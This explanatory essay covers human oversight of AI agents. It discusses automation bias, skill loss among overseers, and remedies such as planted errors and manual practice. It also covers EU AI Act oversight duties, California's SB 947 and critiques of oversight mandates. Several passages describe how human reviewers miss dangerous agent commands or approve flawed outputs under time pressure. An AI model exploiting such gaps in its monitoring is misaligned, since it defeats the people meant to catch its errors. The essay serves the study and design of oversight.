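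The bookkeeper would probably lose little skill by handing over routine approvals, because clicking "allow" on database commands doesn't give her practice in bookkeeping. She would also get less tired. The half-hour limit on watching doesn't apply directly, since the system alerts her to each approval request and she doesn't have to spot it in a stream of events.

She could still accept a wrong recommendation, however, and she would know less about the current state of the accounts. Like the plant operators who arrived early, she would need time to catch up before deciding, so an agent that asks her for a decision should give her that time. Fewer requests also would not preserve her knowledge of ordinary accounts, which she can keep only by continuing to work on some of them.

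### Which remedies have people tried?

Researchers have tested having people answer before they see the AI system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had about 200 people choose ingredients to replace in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were shown a suggestion with an explanation right away, but they still followed some. Participants tended to dislike the versions that helped most.

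Answering first is meant to reduce automation bias. It is practical for a single judgement, such as how much the company owes the packaging supplier this month, but for a whole migration it would mean doing the whole job.

Planted errors have a longer history in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags and then tells the screener about them. One reason is that people often miss things they rarely see. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%.

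Anthropic's trial used a planted command to measure attention, but it did not test whether planting errors makes people more careful. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling people about each planted error straight away might avoid this. But someone still has to think of the errors to plant, so the bookkeeper might catch every swapped digit in a test and still miss an unfamiliar kind of credit note.

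The Polish centres were an accidental test of rotating people between assisted and unaided work, because the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. If they really lost skill, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and if they didn't, the study gives no reason to think they needed the rotation. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Such practice might work better than ordinary shifts without AI, especially if people found out what they had missed, but nobody has tested this yet.

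Aviation has the most experience with manual practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted manual flying performance better than total experience did. This result supports regular practice, although the researchers did not assign pilots to different amounts of it.

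Practising the physical task may not be enough. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Overseeing an agent depends mostly on mental skills like these. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for solving problems, because nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about.

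The company could combine several of these remedies. Suppose the agent reconciles 100 supplier accounts a month, and the bookkeeper does five of them by hand before she sees its results. At an hour each, this adds an average of three minutes per account. In the earlier example, delegating a familiar account saves about 40 minutes. She would practise the work, commit to her own answer and get an independent check on the agent. Nobody has tested whether five accounts a month would maintain her skill.

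### Where will future overseers learn?

Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Offices could face the same problem. Junior hires already make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical recruitment than they used to, though one AI company may not be typical.

Figures on how widely people use AI won't show whether a shortage of people able to oversee it is coming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these figures mostly reflect people using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not across a whole profession. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning that widely, only that current data would not show whether it is.

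Some learners may do well with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the 2018–2025 practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, for signs that AI was replacing practice. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among people who started in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those whose records shifted further towards this pattern performed better without AI. The researchers suggest that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to supplement their practice. The study can't establish cause, but it supports testing future overseers without AI before relying on their judgement.

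Using AI at work may not train people by itself. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the software but showed no clear lasting improvement. The engineers who learned Trio by asking about concepts did better than those who handed over the coding, so a junior might learn more from having the agent explain an account than from having the agent do it.

Companies may still train too few people. A trainee who reconciles an account by hand costs more than an agent today, while the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer. The trainee could get some of the training by doing the monthly hand checks and having the bookkeeper review the results. But if the company picked five of its 100 accounts at random each month, the trainee would have only a 46% chance of handling the packaging supplier's account within a year. The bookkeeper should therefore choose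 some of the accounts herself, starting with those that have rules she has never written down.

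## What does the law ask of the human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, among other duties, for "high-risk" systems. It does not require oversight of an agent that copies invoices, so the bookkeeper's monthly hand checks would be the company's own choice. The Act would be much stricter if the company used the same agent to choose her successor. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

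Suppose the agent reads 600 applications for a trainee job, gives the manager a shortlist of ten and drafts rejections for the other 590. One applicant earned her bookkeeping certificate from a professional body that has since changed its name. The old name isn't on the agent's list of recognised bodies, so the agent scores her as unqualified. As with the packaging supplier, the agent carried out every step correctly and the result looks normal.

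### Which agents count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment, or its intended use can appear in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

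| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies invoices and pays suppliers | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Writes ordinary business software | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Answers employees' general questions | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Employment |
| Judges whether a person can have a loan | High-risk | Essential services |
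| Controls a lift's safety functions | High-risk | Safety component of a regulated product |

The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so the exemption is unlikely to cover an agent that ranks applicants. Mondaq reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's high-risk status, and several agents that coordinate on one high-risk decision count as a single system.

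The high-risk categories depend on what an agent is for, not on how well it handles unfamiliar cases. An agent that misjudges one unusual application in ten has the same status as one that misjudges half of them. A coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk rules, even if it could delete a company's live database.

Most agents are general-purpose. The European Commission would treat such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising showed the agent screening CVs.

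If the provider excludes such uses and the company has the agent rank applicants anyway, the company can become subject to the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives creating an agent to sift CVs as an example. The company would then have to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system complies and register it in an EU database. A small firm writing a page of instructions for an agent might not expect these duties.

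### Later dates and unfinished guidance

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

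Systems already in use by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For agents, much will depend on what counts as a significant change, because a developer can alter a model without changing its name.

The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the duties. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a final version is likely to appear before the duties start.

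A technical standard may matter more to overseers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, which was open for comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says it provides concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers, so it could settle practical questions that the Act leaves open. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has also published a *Human oversight guideline*.

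### What the provider has to make possible

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main oversight rule. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under the third, it must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

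The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that it may misread unusual qualifications, and notice when it does |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a tidy ranking is easy to accept |
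| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a low score is based on |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Interview someone the agent ranked 400th |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent before it sends the rejections |

Clause (a) is the hardest to satisfy when an agent fails on unfamiliar cases. A provider can describe the weaknesses it knows about, but it may never have considered that a professional body might change its name. The mistake also doesn't look like an anomaly, because hundreds of applicants have low scores. The manager sees ten good candidates and has no reason to look for an eleventh. A screen that grouped the rejected applicants by reason, such as "no recognised certificate", would give him a better chance of noticing the mistake.

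Clause (b) requires awareness of automation bias, but being aware of the bias may do little to reduce it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo Cars experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. It notes that people often trust machines even after a warning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider could display a warning on every screen, but it could not control how many applications a deployer tells each manager to review in an hour.

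The manager can usefully override the agent under clause (d) only if he knows which decision is wrong. He needs to know less to stop it under clause (e), since he can stop the whole process as soon as one rejected applicant complains. But a safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a lift. If he stops the agent after 300 rejection emails, he protects the other 290 applicants but can't unsend the emails already sent.

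Only the fifth paragraph requires people to approve each action. It covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before a deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

Two people checking the same decision can still miss most errors if both are inattentive. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two reviewers with that catch rate would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent. Comparing faces is a different task, so the rate there could be much higher.

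### What the deployer has to do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

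If the deployer has reason to think the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when they use one to make, or help make, decisions about those people.

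The competence requirement fits unfamiliar cases fairly well. The bookkeeper might recognise the old name on the certificate, while a manager from another department probably would not. The company should therefore have her review the applications and give her the authority to put someone back on the list.

Article 26 doesn't specify how much time she should have. Reviewing the 600 applications would take 100 minutes at ten seconds each, or 30 hours at three minutes each. The "necessary support" could include enough time, but regulators and courts haven't decided. The article also doesn't require the company to measure how many errors she catches. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* finds that companies asked to document their human oversight often just point to an organisational chart.

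### California's rule on dismissals

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 is narrower. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

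The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. These rules apply from 1 July 2027.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) illustrates the review with an AI system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A person then checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were legally protected leave, so the employer has to discard the system's finding. The case was unfamiliar to the system, or at least the system lacked the decisive fact.

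But the reviewer caught the mistake by looking beyond the timecards. The law lets reviewers corroborate the original output with other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or interviews, but it also lets them use only the data behind that output. A reviewer who rechecked only the timecards would find the same absences and could honestly confirm the wrong conclusion. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* shows that an earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation, which the final text does not.

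The law also doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so employers may argue that their system merely informed a manager's decision. The law partly addresses this by requiring an employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules, once someone has shown that it used the system in a disciplinary decision. The penalty is only $500 per violation, although the state can also seek punitive damages in court.

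California adopted a similar rule for medicine in the same session. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Penda's clinics in Kenya already work this way.

### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person who reviews an AI system's output can tell when it is wrong. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued from earlier research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

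Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard can do more harm than none. An agency that would struggle to defend a faulty algorithm used without human oversight can point to the official who has the final say. The oversight policy then makes the algorithm seem legitimate without making it more accurate, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the official who operates it.

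He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency and stops it from assuming that its staff will catch the algorithm's errors.

The evidence since 2022 largely supports Green's first step. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands Anthropic showed them, and participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. But *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far when it claims there is no evidence that oversight works. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people fixed many trip bookings by correcting the agent's itinerary choices. Green's second step is harder to test because it requires knowing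 whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm if it could not have promised human review.

### What a mandate can still achieve

Supporters of mandates can accept much of this, because catching individual errors is only one reason to require a person.

The California law also holds employers accountable for dismissals, so they can't defend one by saying that the software decided. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, argues in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) that AI must remain a tool under human control. His office says that software for managing workplaces has led to mistaken dismissals.

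Mandates also make decisions easier to contest. The employee on protected leave knows why she was absent, even if the system has no record of the reason and the reviewer is unaware of it. A notice and a named contact let her supply it. This may be the best defence of mandates for agents that fail on unfamiliar cases, since the people affected often know what is unusual about their own.

Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a similar right to ask for human intervention in certain decisions made solely by automated means, and to contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the result.

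The third benefit is the power to stop a system. A manager who learns that the agent has rejected several qualified applicants can halt it without knowing which other decisions are wrong. If no one had that authority, a known fault could continue while the company worked out who was in charge.

These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't show that the person makes the original decisions more accurate. They also depend on someone finding out about the mistake. A dismissed employee will know about the dismissal, but a rejected applicant may assume that other people were better qualified.

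### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Blaming the operator in this way protects the technology and the organisation.

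One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but she argued that the focus on those errors drew attention away from how automation had shaped their skills and what they could understand in the moment.

Suppose the bookkeeper has to approve 1,200 of the agent's payments in a six-hour day, which gives her 18 seconds for each. The packaging supplier's payment appears as £1,200 with a matching total, and she clicks "approve". When the company discovers that it overpaid by £400, the log shows her name and the time, but not that a manager set the daily quota, that a designer left the bank history off the screen, or that the migration removed the step where she used to subtract the credits.

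She had the formal power to refuse the payment, but almost no chance to discover that she should. Something similar could happen to senior engineers at Amazon, who reportedly have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Whether they can exercise real judgement will depend on how many changes they receive and how much time they get.

The AI Act gives the human overseer some protection, because the duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on organisations. An overseer could argue that her employer never gave her the support the law requires. But that argument would not stop the employer from disciplining her, and members of regulated professions have duties of their own. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a lawyer or doctor who consistently defers to an agent may lose the defence of having used independent judgement.

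### Approving every action

In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic warned policymakers that rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wanted rules to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

As evidence, it reported that people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. The figures also describe what people do, which is not necessarily what keeps them safe.

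Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, although its later trial of permission requests supports the advice. Anthropic's preferred alternative is harder to enforce, because a company could claim that its staff are "in a position" to intervene even if they never do. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test before release, and that people may be slower to give up approvals in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

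Neither the AI Act nor the California law contains a general rule of the kind Anthropic opposes. An agent might make 200 tool calls while gathering evidence about an employee, but the California reviewer has to corroborate only the decision to discipline or dismiss. Under a rule like California's, people check the consequential decision and leave the individual steps to other safeguards.

### A rule for unfamiliar cases

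The company could turn Green's proposal into a practical test. Before relying on the bookkeeper's review, it would mix applications with known errors into her normal workload and count how many she caught. If she caught 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate would run from about 78% to 97%. A regulator could set a minimum rate based on how much harm a missed error would do. The errors would have to include unusual cases that look ordinary, like the renamed certificate, but the test would still cover only the kinds of case someone had thought of.

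To find the rest, the commentary on Mondaq suggests that organisations check randomly chosen cases outside the normal review queue, look for right answers that the agent reached for the wrong reason, and make clear that staff should stop an agent when something looks even slightly wrong. If the bookkeeper read a random 60 of the 590 rejected applications in full, she would have about a 10% chance of seeing any particular application. If the renamed certificate affected 15 applicants, she would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one of them. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones.

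According to the same commentary, Singapore's framework for agentic AI expects organisations to use monitoring agents as well, since people can't read everything that agents record. A monitoring agent could check more of the records, but if it used the same list of professional bodies, it would miss the certificate too.

Legislators could add two requirements that follow from the evidence on agents, although none of these sources proposes them as law. Reviewers of serious decisions would have to consult at least one source the agent had not used, which would close the gap in California's rule on corroboration. Deployers would also have to repeat their tests whenever the model or harness changed.

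Requiring evidence in advance could delay useful systems, since an organisation may not know how well its oversight works until staff have tried it on real cases. A law could therefore allow a limited trial first, like Penda's, and require the evidence before wider use. Even that would be expensive for small companies, so the requirement makes most sense for decisions about someone's health, job or liberty.
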